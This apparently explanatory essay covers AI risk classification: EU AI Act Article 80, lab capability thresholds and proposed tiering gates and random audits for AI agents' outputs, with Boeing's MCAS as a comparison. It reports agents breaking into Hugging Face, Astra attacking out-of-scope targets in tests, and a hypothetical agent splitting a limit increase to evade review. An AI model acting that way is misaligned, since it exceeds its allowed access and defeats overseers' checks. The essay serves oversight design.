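The European Commission's *Article 80* covers how authorities correct a rating that is too low. If a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale, has "sufficient reason" to think an exempted system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it requires the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and may set a deadline. The authority can search the EU database for doubtful cases.

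Article 80 provides for fines if a provider misses the deadline or misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under this article, which is reasonable. But a provider that lowered the rating on purpose and corrects it in time also avoids a fine unless the authority can prove its motive. Congressional investigators could not establish a motive for the MCAS rating even with Boeing's internal emails, and an authority with only the provider's own written assessment will usually know less.

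A provider that expects a lenient reading therefore risks little by claiming the exemption first. In most cases, the worst result is having to meet the requirements late. An authority might also try to fine it for not meeting them sooner, but Article 80 does not make clear whether it can.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It changed surrounding details but left the wording of the exemption, the duty to document and register, and Article 80 as they were.

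The amendment removed two items from the database entry. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows the earlier list, under which a provider had to give a short summary of why its system was not high-risk and name the countries where it was available. The entry still gives the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on. EU lawmakers called the change more proportionate and noted that the provider still has to write its assessment, which authorities can request.

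Removing the summary seems to save providers little, because it only condensed an assessment that they must write anyway. Everyone else loses more, because a rejected job applicant or a journalist will be able to find out that a company claimed its software does a "preparatory task", but not how it justified the claim. Authorities will have to request the full assessment to judge how strong the company's case is.

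The amendment also postponed classification and the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 80 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. Authorities therefore already have the power to correct providers' ratings, but they can do little with it before December 2027 because no provider has to make those ratings yet.

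A system that is on the market before the new date may not need a rating, because the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Other providers that launch a system in November 2027 can avoid the high-risk duties until they make a design change that counts as significant. Boeing kept its rating through the redesign of MCAS by making a similar judgement about how significant a change was.

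Under the amendment, an AI system inside a regulated product does not count as a safety component if it is used only for convenience, performance or similar purposes. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as one regardless of its purpose. This second test is based on the effects of failure, much as a functional hazard assessment is, so it would cover a function like MCAS, whose stated purpose was to make the airplane handle properly.

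The amendment also gives the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, sole charge of most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep several sensitive areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's similar tool built on the same model.

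The Office has the powers of a national authority, which should include reclassifying systems under Article 80. It can also enter a company's premises, order access to its AI systems and appoint independent auditors. A company that obstructs it faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. This is a much stronger check than the FAA's informal reliance on Boeing's briefings, but someone at the Office first has to suspect that a rating is wrong.

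### How many systems are hard to classify?

The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and other systems. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The vendor Secure Privacy says the consultation ran until 23 July and the final text is due by the end of the year. It also says the draft favours treating a system as high-risk when its classification is genuinely doubtful.

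That would help only with providers who admit to doubt. The guidelines are also not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explains. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

The best-known estimate of how many AI systems are hard to classify is from 2023, when the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, classified 106 systems used in companies. It rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40 percent. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so the share of unclear cases may well be different under the final text. If it is close to 40 percent, the provider's own reading of the law will decide the rating for many systems.

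### Capability thresholds at the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic rate a model by what it can do, whatever its intended use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could create entirely new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

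At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a risk level, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The people who build a model aren't the only ones who rate it, but everyone involved works for or oversees the company, which wants to release the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to thresholds. Under the version in force in 2025, the company's chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A high rating therefore commits Anthropic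 to less on pausing than it did before.

### "Cannot rule out" as a rule of doubt

Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, or its testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. A laboratory that raised a model's risk rating only on proof of a dangerous ability would therefore tend to rate its models too low.

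In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. But it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same in cybersecurity. It had rated a previous coding model below High but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the first time it had done so in this area, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold, according to its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

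Boeing had no such rule, so the test pilot's slow reaction in 2012 raised doubts about the MCAS rating without changing it.

OpenAI has since applied the rule at its top level. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, and it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) adds that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The rating seems to have changed how OpenAI worked on the model and what it released, though it delayed the release by weeks at most.

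A rule of doubt still leaves the company some discretion. No test can prove that an ability is completely absent, so in practice "cannot rule out" must mean that the doubt exceeds some level, which the company sets. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because helping a capable group is different from enabling a new kind of weapon. But the distinction is subtle, and Anthropic was judging its own product.

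### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A high rating also protects people only if the company applies the safeguards that go with it. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, designed to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex. The group considered this a breach of a California law that holds large developers to their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

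OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the model's safety report.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't carry out a long plan alone has less opportunity to sabotage anything. OpenAI also published its interpretation with the model, before anyone had complained. But the report's introduction says that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards" and mentions no exception. The Midas Project cites this passage in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, where it also complains that laboratories write the standards they are graded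 against. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and is no more neutral than OpenAI. Still, when a company clarifies an ambiguous rule in its report on the first model affected, it has an obvious reason to prefer the less demanding interpretation.

OpenAI did not rate this model too low, and it assumed the higher capability level where there was doubt. But it then interpreted its own unclear obligations in the way that required less of it, which had the same effect on the safeguards in question as a lower rating.

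The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment that its framework requires for large-scale internal use. The attack shows that models can do serious damage during internal testing, before customers have access, which these safeguards are meant to prevent. It does not show what the framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

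### Outsiders who check the laboratories

Most outside checks on the laboratories' ratings took place after the ratings were made. The Midas Project worked from published reports. Independent researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack the month after it happened.

The British government's AI Security Institute had access to Astra before its release. It ran the model in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on a software supplier that was outside the permitted targets, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The institute reported these results on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, although OpenAI may have learned of them sooner. The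 results don't measure how often the released version would do this, because its safeguards are on.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI laboratories. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. In early October, both pledges were still too recent to judge by results.

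Boeing's authorized representatives already had this kind of inside access, but they depended on the company and did not have to report a doubtful rating. Embedded evaluators would improve on that arrangement if they saw the test results before the AI company settled the rating, and if they could take a disagreement outside the company.

On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company can keep a risk rating that its auditor disputes.

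## Which rules make a low tier hard to obtain?

Outside evaluators can examine only a few models a year, while a gate may sort thousands of outputs a day, so most of the protection against a convenient low rating has to come from the gate's rules for assigning tiers. The table lists seven such rules and the part of the MCAS record that each one addresses. The full set is a proposal, not an established standard, but engineers and AI researchers already use versions of most of the rules.

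| Rule | What happened with MCAS |
|---|---|
| The gate computes the tier from what an output can change, not from its description | Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to speed trim |
| The highest tier among an output's effects applies to the whole output | Boeing rated the malfunction hazardous in a wind-up turn but major in ordinary flight |
| The gate adds up related small outputs | Boeing judged repeated activation no worse than a single one |
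| Human rescue earns no credit until someone has tested it under realistic conditions | Boeing's tests left out the alerts that accompany a false sensor reading |
| A rating lapses when the scope, the permissions or the model changes | The class survived a fourfold increase in how far MCAS could move the stabilizer |
| Raising a tier needs no reason; lowering one needs evidence and a second party | Colleagues explained away the engineers' doubts in 2016 |
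| Unknown means high | Boeing kept its class after one of two test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond |

### The tier as a formula

An output can have several effects, and the gate rates each one. The severity of an effect, S(e), runs from 0 for no effect to 4 for catastrophic, as in aviation. The credit for reversibility, R(e), is 1 if someone has tested a way to undo the effect before it does harm, and otherwise 0. The tier is then:

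tier = max over all effects e of [S(e) − R(e)]

Suppose outputs in tiers 3 and 4 get the full check and the rest get a quick automatic one. The gate assigns a change the highest rating among its effects, so harmless effects can't dilute a serious one. If it averaged the ratings, a change with nine harmless effects and one rated 3 would score 0.3 and get only the quick check. An effect judged reversible has its rating lowered by at most one step, so a catastrophic effect still gets the full check even if everyone wrongly believes it can be undone.

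For example, a company's payment service automatically sends approved refunds, up to $50,000 a day. An agent working through a backlog edits the configuration and raises the limit to $200,000. The company's severity scale classes a possible extra loss of up to $10,000 a day as minor, up to $100,000 as major, up to $1 million as hazardous, and anything above that as catastrophic.

| Effect | Severity | Credit for reversibility | Result |
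|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the edited file could hold up refunds | 1 | 1, because staff have tested restoring the old file | 0 |
| A fraud or software fault could drain $150,000 a day more than before | 3 | 0, because no one can recall the payments | 3 |

The change belongs in tier 3 and gets the full check. A sorter that considered only the file would have put it in tier 0, since restoring a file is easy. That would be a mistake, because the harm comes from the payments the edit permits. Any output that widens what a system may do should be rated as severe as the worst thing it newly allows.

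The credit could be graded instead of a single step. *POLAR* (2026), a system for agents that handle customer requests, gives each action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores 1. If another action can only compensate for it, the score drops by the share lost, so a booking that can be cancelled at a 20 percent loss would score 0.8. Effects outside the system, such as a message already sent, score 0. *POLAR* also adds up the losses over a sequence of actions. It computes the scores from written relations between tools, so the same action always gets the same score, whereas a baseline in its tests asks a model to answer "reversible" or "irreversible". But someone has to write those relations, and a wrong entry makes the score wrong every time.

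### Effects instead of descriptions

A House report on the MAX, quoted by Good Morning America, faulted Boeing for having "failed to appropriately classify MCAS as a safety-critical system". An accurate but harmless-sounding description had helped hide what the function could do. A gate avoids relying on descriptions if it classifies an action by the command itself, its arguments and the permissions it runs with, or by the effects of a trial run.

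A call's tier should depend on its arguments as well as the tool's name. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small AI agents that hand difficult steps to a larger model, sorts each call into one of four tiers by its reversibility and its "blast radius" (how much it can affect). A narrow search is in the lowest tier, but the same tool can be two or three tiers higher if its arguments make it export everything. The tiers are research labels, not a security standard, but any gate could copy the study's precaution of fixing the boundaries between tiers before testing and not adjusting them to improve the agent's success rate.

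The risk of read-only access is easy to underrate because reading changes nothing in the system. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) rates every read-only tool as low-risk. That works for looking up one order, but a bulk export of customer records can do permanent harm once the records leave the company. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) handles this better by grading actions on a twelve-class scale and adjusting separately for the agent's authority over data, which can raise the risk rating of an agent that only reads.

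The main drawback is that someone has to describe every tool's possible effects and update the descriptions when the tools change. The rule fails where a description is incomplete. *SPA* (2026), which proposes data-flow protection for long-running agents, notes a similar weakness in other systems, whose guarantees depend on individually written tool policies being correct and complete.

### The highest effect sets the tier

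Researchers who track data through AI agents already combine ratings by taking the stricter one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system that attaches a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", to every message, tool argument and result. When the agent combines data, the result gets a label at least as strict as any of the originals. For example, a payment drafted from a stranger's email and the company's own address book counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a written policy and makes the call only if the policy allows it.

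Unlike the formula, this approach considers where an output's inputs came from as well as what the output does. Security researchers have long held that unreliable data should not influence actions that require reliable data. MCAS broke that principle by moving the stabilizer based on data from one unchecked sensor.

Strict labels spread, however, because once an agent has read one outside document, everything it does afterwards may count as untrusted. A gate that treated all of it as high-tier would soon be overloaded. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the model that plans the work never reads the untrusted material directly. It also describes policies that always permit calls without consequences. These policies reduce the load, but they let whoever decides which calls have consequences exempt calls from the stricter checks.

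Taking the maximum severity can also give too low a tier when several lesser effects are serious together. For complex systems that could fail in this way, the FAA stresses that teams from several disciplines need to classify failures. When several effects fall on the same people or account, the gate should rate their combined effect.

### The same change in ten parts

Suppose the agent raises the refund limit to $200,000 in ten steps of $15,000. Each step adds a possible loss of $15,000 a day, which is classed as major, so each step is in tier 2 and none gets the full check.

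A gate can prevent this by measuring each change against the last value that passed a full check, here $50,000. After six steps the total increase is $90,000, which is still major. The seventh step brings it to $105,000, which is hazardous, so that step goes to tier 3 and the reviewer judges the whole increase. If the reviewer refuses, the limit should return to $50,000. The agent can still reach $140,000 without a full check, but it could have done so with a single request for $90,000 more, so it gains nothing by splitting the increase into steps.

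The running total should reset only after a full check. If it reset every week, the agent could add $90,000 a week indefinitely. The gate also has to group changes by what they affect, not by who makes them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that several agents can together carry out an action that none of them could take alone, so a total kept for each agent would miss it. Grouping by what changes affect can still fail if the agent raises limits on ten services that draw on the same bank account and the gate has no record of the connection.

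#### How cars and airplanes handle splitting

Safety engineers split requirements too, and their standards specify when splitting may lower the level of each part. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the car standard ISO 26262, rates requirements from QM (ordinary quality control) through A, B and C to D, the strictest. Azevedo, Parker and colleagues, in *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, explain that QM counts as 0, A as 1, and so on up to D as 4. If a level D hazard occurs only when two independent parts both fail, their levels must add up to 4, so two level B parts are enough. A part that can cause the hazard alone keeps the full level D.

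Splitting a level D part into two level B parts saves money. On a rough cost scale that Azevedo and colleagues use, the level D part costs 50 units and the two level B parts cost 40 together. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that under ISO 26262, the parts each inherit the original level if they aren't sufficiently independent, which removes the saving.

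Aviation rules don't let four independent level D parts cover a level A hazard, though the arithmetic, taken literally, would. A function whose failure would be catastrophic needs at least one part developed to level A or two independent parts at level B, and no other part may fall below level C. Engineers must also put the parts together under level A rules. Beland, a Boeing engineer, presented these rules in draft in *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008) and explained that splitting a function repeatedly doesn't loosen them, so four level D items can never make up a level A function.

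People adapt the rules to their needs even with such limits. Drawing on their experience helping to develop the car standard, D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013) found in *ASIL Decomposition* that companies did not always apply the method as intended. One likely reason they give is that designers start with components that already have a level and try to combine them to reach the level they need. Anyone who knows a gate's thresholds can work backwards in the same way.

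None of these allowances should apply to a split output. Two redundant parts can share a requirement because both must fail before anyone is harmed, but ten limit increases all take effect, so their harm adds up. A gate could still borrow the car industry's notation, in which a part keeps its original level in brackets. According to fs-micro's *Article #56*, a requirement marked QM(B) came from a level B requirement. It needs only ordinary quality control itself, but engineers integrate it under level B rules. Marking a small change 2(3) would remind the reviewer that it is part of a tier 3 output.

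### Credit for human rescue

Anyone who wants a lower tier can argue that a person will notice the problem in time. Under the FAA's 2024 circular, a manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that the airplane gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can be expected to act correctly in time. It should also consider what happens if they act late or not at all. But once those conditions seem to be met, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will succeed.

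A gate's developer can instead measure human performance by planting dangerous outputs among the real ones. In aviation, moving a failure condition from hazardous to major allows it to occur 100 times as often, so a reviewer would have to stop 99 of every 100 dangerous outputs to earn a full step of credit. To be 95 percent confident of that, the developer would need about 300 planted cases with no misses, or about 470 with one. Ten reviewers who each received one planted case a day would take six working weeks to review 300. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so they would have earned no credit.

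The planted cases also have to appear under normal conditions, late in a long session and among other warnings. Reviewers who expect a test will do better than usual, as Boeing's test pilots may have done. A team that can't run such tests can still have people review outputs, but the gate should rate each output as if no one will step in.

### When a rating lapses

Many gates store ratings so that a familiar command doesn't need a new decision each time. A stored rating is valid only while the things it depended on stay the same. The gate can record a fingerprint of the program a command runs, its permissions and the model that issues it. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the contents do. If any fingerprint differs, the rating expires and the gate treats the output as unknown.

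The FAA asks for something similar when a manufacturer modifies an airplane. The manufacturer must at least assess how the change affects the system safety assessment, though the result may be a simple statement that the old assessment still applies. Boeing in effect concluded that the old hazard class for MCAS still applied. In a gate, a statement like this should rest on a comparison the requester doesn't control, such as trial runs before and after the change.

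The renewal workload depends on how often things change. A team with 200 stored ratings that last 20 working days on average would renew about 10 a day, but a new model would cancel all 200 at once. People are likely to approve 200 renewals in bulk, so the gate should renew a rating automatically when the trial runs match and send only the differences to a person. Fingerprints also miss changes outside the company, such as when a supplier alters an online service without notice. An expiry date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.

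### Raising and lowering a tier

When several people or programs rate an output, the highest rating should stand until someone justifies a lower one. Raising a tier should require no justification, because the worst result is usually an unnecessary check. The engineer who suggested in 2012 that a catastrophic rating might apply needed colleagues to agree. Under this rule, the higher rating would have applied at once, and anyone who wanted a lower one would have had to justify it.

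Aviation does much of its independent checking after the hazard class is set. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, the software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A, 33 of which someone independent has to verify. Level C has 62 objectives, eight of them with independence. Moving from A to C removes only nine objectives but 25 of the 33 independent checks. All of these checks come too late to prevent a wrong classification. In 2008 Beland listed several problems for the new rules to solve, including that the initial level "has not always been based on rigorous safety analysis".

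When someone lowers a tier, the gate should require both a second party who doesn't gain from the lower tier and evidence about effects, such as a trial run with a smaller result or a narrowed permission. A deadline or a reassuring description doesn't count as evidence.

A second rater helps less when both raters tend to make the same mistakes. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Suppose each of two reviewing models wrongly accepts 10 of every 100 unjustified requests to lower a tier. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one of the 100 gets past both models. If half of each model's mistakes have a shared cause, such as the same training data or the same misleading description, about five get past both. With two copies of one model, nearly all 10 may get through, so the copies should count as one rater.

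### Unknown means high

After the slow simulator result in 2012, the engineer who had reacted faster replied that more analysis was needed, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Boeing kept the lower hazard class while the question was open. If the rules had required the higher class in cases of doubt, the condition would have been classed as catastrophic until new tests showed otherwise, and Boeing would have had a reason to pay for those tests.

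The FAA's circular contains two defaults of this kind. It advises manufacturers to class the loss of a warning as major unless they can show otherwise. It also advises them to build in extra caution when they can't validate an important assumption, for instance because the system is new, though they may relax that caution later with data from service. A gate on AI outputs also needs a way to relax its default, or everything unfamiliar would stay in the top tier permanently.

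*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gate on agents' actions that could support such a default. Its action types include "unknown", and its verdicts include "review", which holds an action until a person or a further policy decides. The default would send every unknown action to review. The gate also uses the session's history when it evaluates each action.

Models that have to choose a category tend to choose one even when the evidence is weak, so the gate shouldn't rely on the sorter to label an action unknown. Fixed conditions work better. An action could count as unknown if its tool isn't on the list, if the gate can't read the program the action would run, or if no trial run was possible.

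### What the rules cost in checks

All seven rules err toward the higher tier, so they send more harmless outputs to the full check. That creates pressure to weaken the gate, and many Claude Code users responded to such pressure by exempting commands from approval.

The checking load depends mainly on how often the sorter rates a harmless output high, because harmless outputs are far more common than dangerous ones. For the table, suppose that an organisation's agents produce 10,000 outputs a day, 100 of them dangerous, that the sorter misses 5 of the dangerous ones, and that the full check takes a person five minutes.

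| Harmless outputs rated high | Harmless outputs checked | Dangerous outputs checked | Total | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 95 | 145 | 12 |
| 2% | 198 | 95 | 293 | 24 |
| 10% | 990 | 95 | 1,085 | 90 |
| 30% | 2,970 | 95 | 3,065 | 255 |

Catching the last five dangerous outputs would add only five checks, while raising the false-high rate from 2 to 10 percent adds almost 800. If the full check were a three-second program, even the bottom row would need only about two and a half hours of computing. The objection therefore matters mainly where the full check involves people or a proof that takes work to write.

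A stricter sorter can reduce safety by giving reviewers too much to check. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the dangerous outputs they receive when they have 293 outputs to check. With the sorter that misses 5 of the 100 dangerous outputs, they stop about 85. A stricter sorter misses only 1 but has a false-high rate of 10 percent, so the same reviewers receive 1,089 outputs and have about a quarter of the time for each. If their catch rate drops to 50 percent, they stop about 50. They would have to catch more than about 86 percent for the stricter sorter to improve safety. The FAA recognises the same problem in aviation and asks manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts and keep false warnings to a minimum.

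An automatic check between the sorter and the reviewers can solve much of this. Suppose it clears 95 percent of the harmless outputs that the stricter sorter flagged and wrongly clears 5 percent of the dangerous ones. The reviewers then get 144 outputs, 94 of them dangerous. At a 90 percent catch rate, they again stop about 85, with half the work. This result depends on the automatic check making few mistakes. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier, for example, cut false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

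The rules also differ in how much work they add.

| Rule | What determines the extra load | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Rate effects, not descriptions | May reduce the load, since a harmless command no longer alarms the sorter because of its wording | Caper's model blocked far fewer safe tasks when it could see a command's effects |
| Add up related outputs | How often a running total crosses a threshold | One full check for the ten refund-limit changes |
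| Second party for lowering a tier | How many people ask for a lower tier | 20 requests a day, 20 short reviews |
| Ratings lapse | How often programs, permissions or models change | 10 renewals a day for 200 stored ratings, and 200 on the day of a new model |
| Unknown means high | How many new kinds of action appear | 500 unfamiliar outputs of 25 kinds need 25 checks if the gate stores a rating for each kind, and 500 if it doesn't |
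| Highest effect applies, with strict data labels | How much outside material the agents read | Every consequential action after an agent opens an outside document |
| No credit for human rescue | How many outputs had a low tier because a person was expected to catch mistakes | All outputs of that kind, every day |

A team that can't adopt all seven rules could start with the first three, which add little work and would have caught the split refund limit. Refusing credit for human rescue is probably the most burdensome rule, but dropping it would let the team assume that people will catch failures, as Boeing assumed pilots would. An easier response is to make dangerous actions rarer. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* hides risky tools from the agent until the task has produced the required authorization, so many risky actions never reach the gate.

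The settings of the gate need protection as well. Raising the threshold for a full check from tier 3 to tier 4 widens what a system may do, and its effects include every tier 3 output that would then skip the full check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats changes to such controls as risk-amplifying, citing the setting that stops people from altering a program's main copy without review. Under the formula, loosening the gate would need the full check, and under the rule on lowering tiers it would need evidence and a second party. These protections still fail if the requester's manager also decides the second party's pay, as happened with Boeing's authorized representatives.

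## How much random auditing does a low tier need?

A rule for assigning tiers can fail unnoticed, because an output wrongly rated low skips the full check. A random audit does not depend on the sorter being right. The gate sends a random share of low-tier outputs to the full check and records how often the result conflicts with the low rating.

The random selection of outputs to audit has to happen after the sorter has fixed its rating, and neither the sorter nor the agent should be able to predict which outputs will be selected. An audit of the first 300 outputs each morning would be easy to avoid. The gate can hold an audited output until the check is finished, or let it take effect and check it afterwards. Checking afterwards reveals the harm without preventing it, which may be good enough for a file edit but is too late for a payment.

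### The chance of catching a misrating

Suppose the gate audits each low-tier output with probability q. A misrated output then escapes with probability 1 − q, and n misrated outputs all escape with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share audited (q) | 1 misrated output | 10 misrated outputs | 100 misrated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
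| 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

A small audit finds common faults faster than rare ones. If a sorter lets five dangerous outputs a day into the low tier, a 3 percent audit catches at least one of them on 14 percent of days, or about once a week. After the first catch, the team can look for other outputs misrated because of the same rule or blind spot.

The formula assumes that the full check recognises every misrated output. If reviewers recognise only half of them, a 3 percent audit catches about as many as a 1.5 percent audit would if reviewers recognised them all.

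The same calculation shows how many audits it takes to find a fault that occurs at a given rate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use it to plan audits of AI-written research code. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5 percent, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Extending their table to 1 percent gives 459. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that when failures are rare, auditors also follow warning signs, while still choosing some of the work at random to track trends. They have not tested the scheme in a laboratory.

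### What a clean sample leaves open

If m random audits of the low tier find nothing misrated, the misrated share could still plausibly be as high as about 3/m. When a share p is misrated, all m audits come back clean with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Taking 5 percent as the cutoff for plausibility and solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

For a low tier of 10,000 outputs a day, the limits are:

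| Clean audits | Misratings could still be as high as | Per day | Work at 5 minutes each | Work at 3 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 25 hours | 15 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 250 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2,500 hours | 25 hours |

So a team that audits 300 outputs and finds no mistakes may have anywhere from zero to about 100 misratings that day. If it finds one mistake, the upper limit rises to about 160.

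The misrating rate that a clean sample can't rule out depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the size of the tier. A clean sample of 300 from a million outputs also leaves room for a 1 percent rate, or 10,000 misratings. A team can add up its audits over time, so 300 a day for ten days counts as 3,000, but a new model or any other change to the sorter, the agent or its tools restarts the count.

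A few clean runs can't rule out a high damage rate. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeated the same tasks with AI agents and counted how often a run did damage. After eight clean runs of a task, the damage rate could still be as high as 36.9 percent, and after 16 it could be as high as 20.6 percent. These limits come from a slightly stricter formula than 3/m. In one task, which involved a change request, agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would all be clean about a third of the time. A gate that stores a rating for a familiar kind of command therefore shouldn't treat one clean audit as clearance for the whole kind.

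Automatic audits make larger samples affordable. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a study of risks in companies' AI agents, estimates that its audit costs $0.0028 per action and typically takes 0.43 seconds. At that price, auditing each day's 10,000 low-tier outputs would cost $28. The study suggests auditing actions with outside effects before they happen, and lower-risk internal actions afterward or by sampling.

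However, it ran the audit on recorded actions and blocked nothing. It counted a flagged action only if a replay in an isolated copy confirmed a policy violation. This removes false alarms but can't reveal violations the audit never flagged. A team that runs such a program on everything still needs to send a random sample to a stronger check to find out what the program misses.

### Rare, severe errors

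A uniform audit rate puts most of the effort into outputs that could do little harm. Suppose the low tier contains 100 minor misratings a day that cost $100 each, plus a severe one every 50 days that costs $1 million. The minor misratings cost $10,000 a day in total, while the severe ones cost an average of $20,000 a day. A 3 percent audit would find about three minor misratings a day, but it would find a severe one only every 1,667 days on average, or more than four and a half years.

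The remedy is to audit more of the outputs that could do serious harm. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 outputs touch payments, passwords or customer records, and that the severe misratings are among those 500. The team still does 300 audits a day but uses 200 of them on this group.

| Group | Outputs a day | Audits at a uniform 3% | Possible misratings if all are clean | Weighted audits | Possible misratings if all are clean |
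|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could do serious harm | 500 | 15 | 90 | 200 | 7 |
| The rest | 9,500 | 285 | 100 | 100 | 280 |

The team now audits 40 percent of the dangerous group, so it would catch a severe misrating after 125 days on average instead of 1,667. But it knows less about the minor misratings. To estimate the total number of misratings, it has to weight each one it finds by the inverse of the chance of auditing it. A misrating found in the dangerous group counts as 2.5, and one found in the other group counts as 95.

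The audit weights must come from facts such as permissions and amounts of money, not from the agent's description of its output. Every output also needs some chance of an audit, because the weights may be wrong. If a team gave no weight to a harmless-looking configuration file, its audits would never reveal that the file controls a payment limit.

### When a low rating pays

Audits can also discourage people from choosing low ratings for convenience. Let s be what a low rating saves, d the chance that someone discovers it, and P the penalty. The low rating pays when:

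s > d × P

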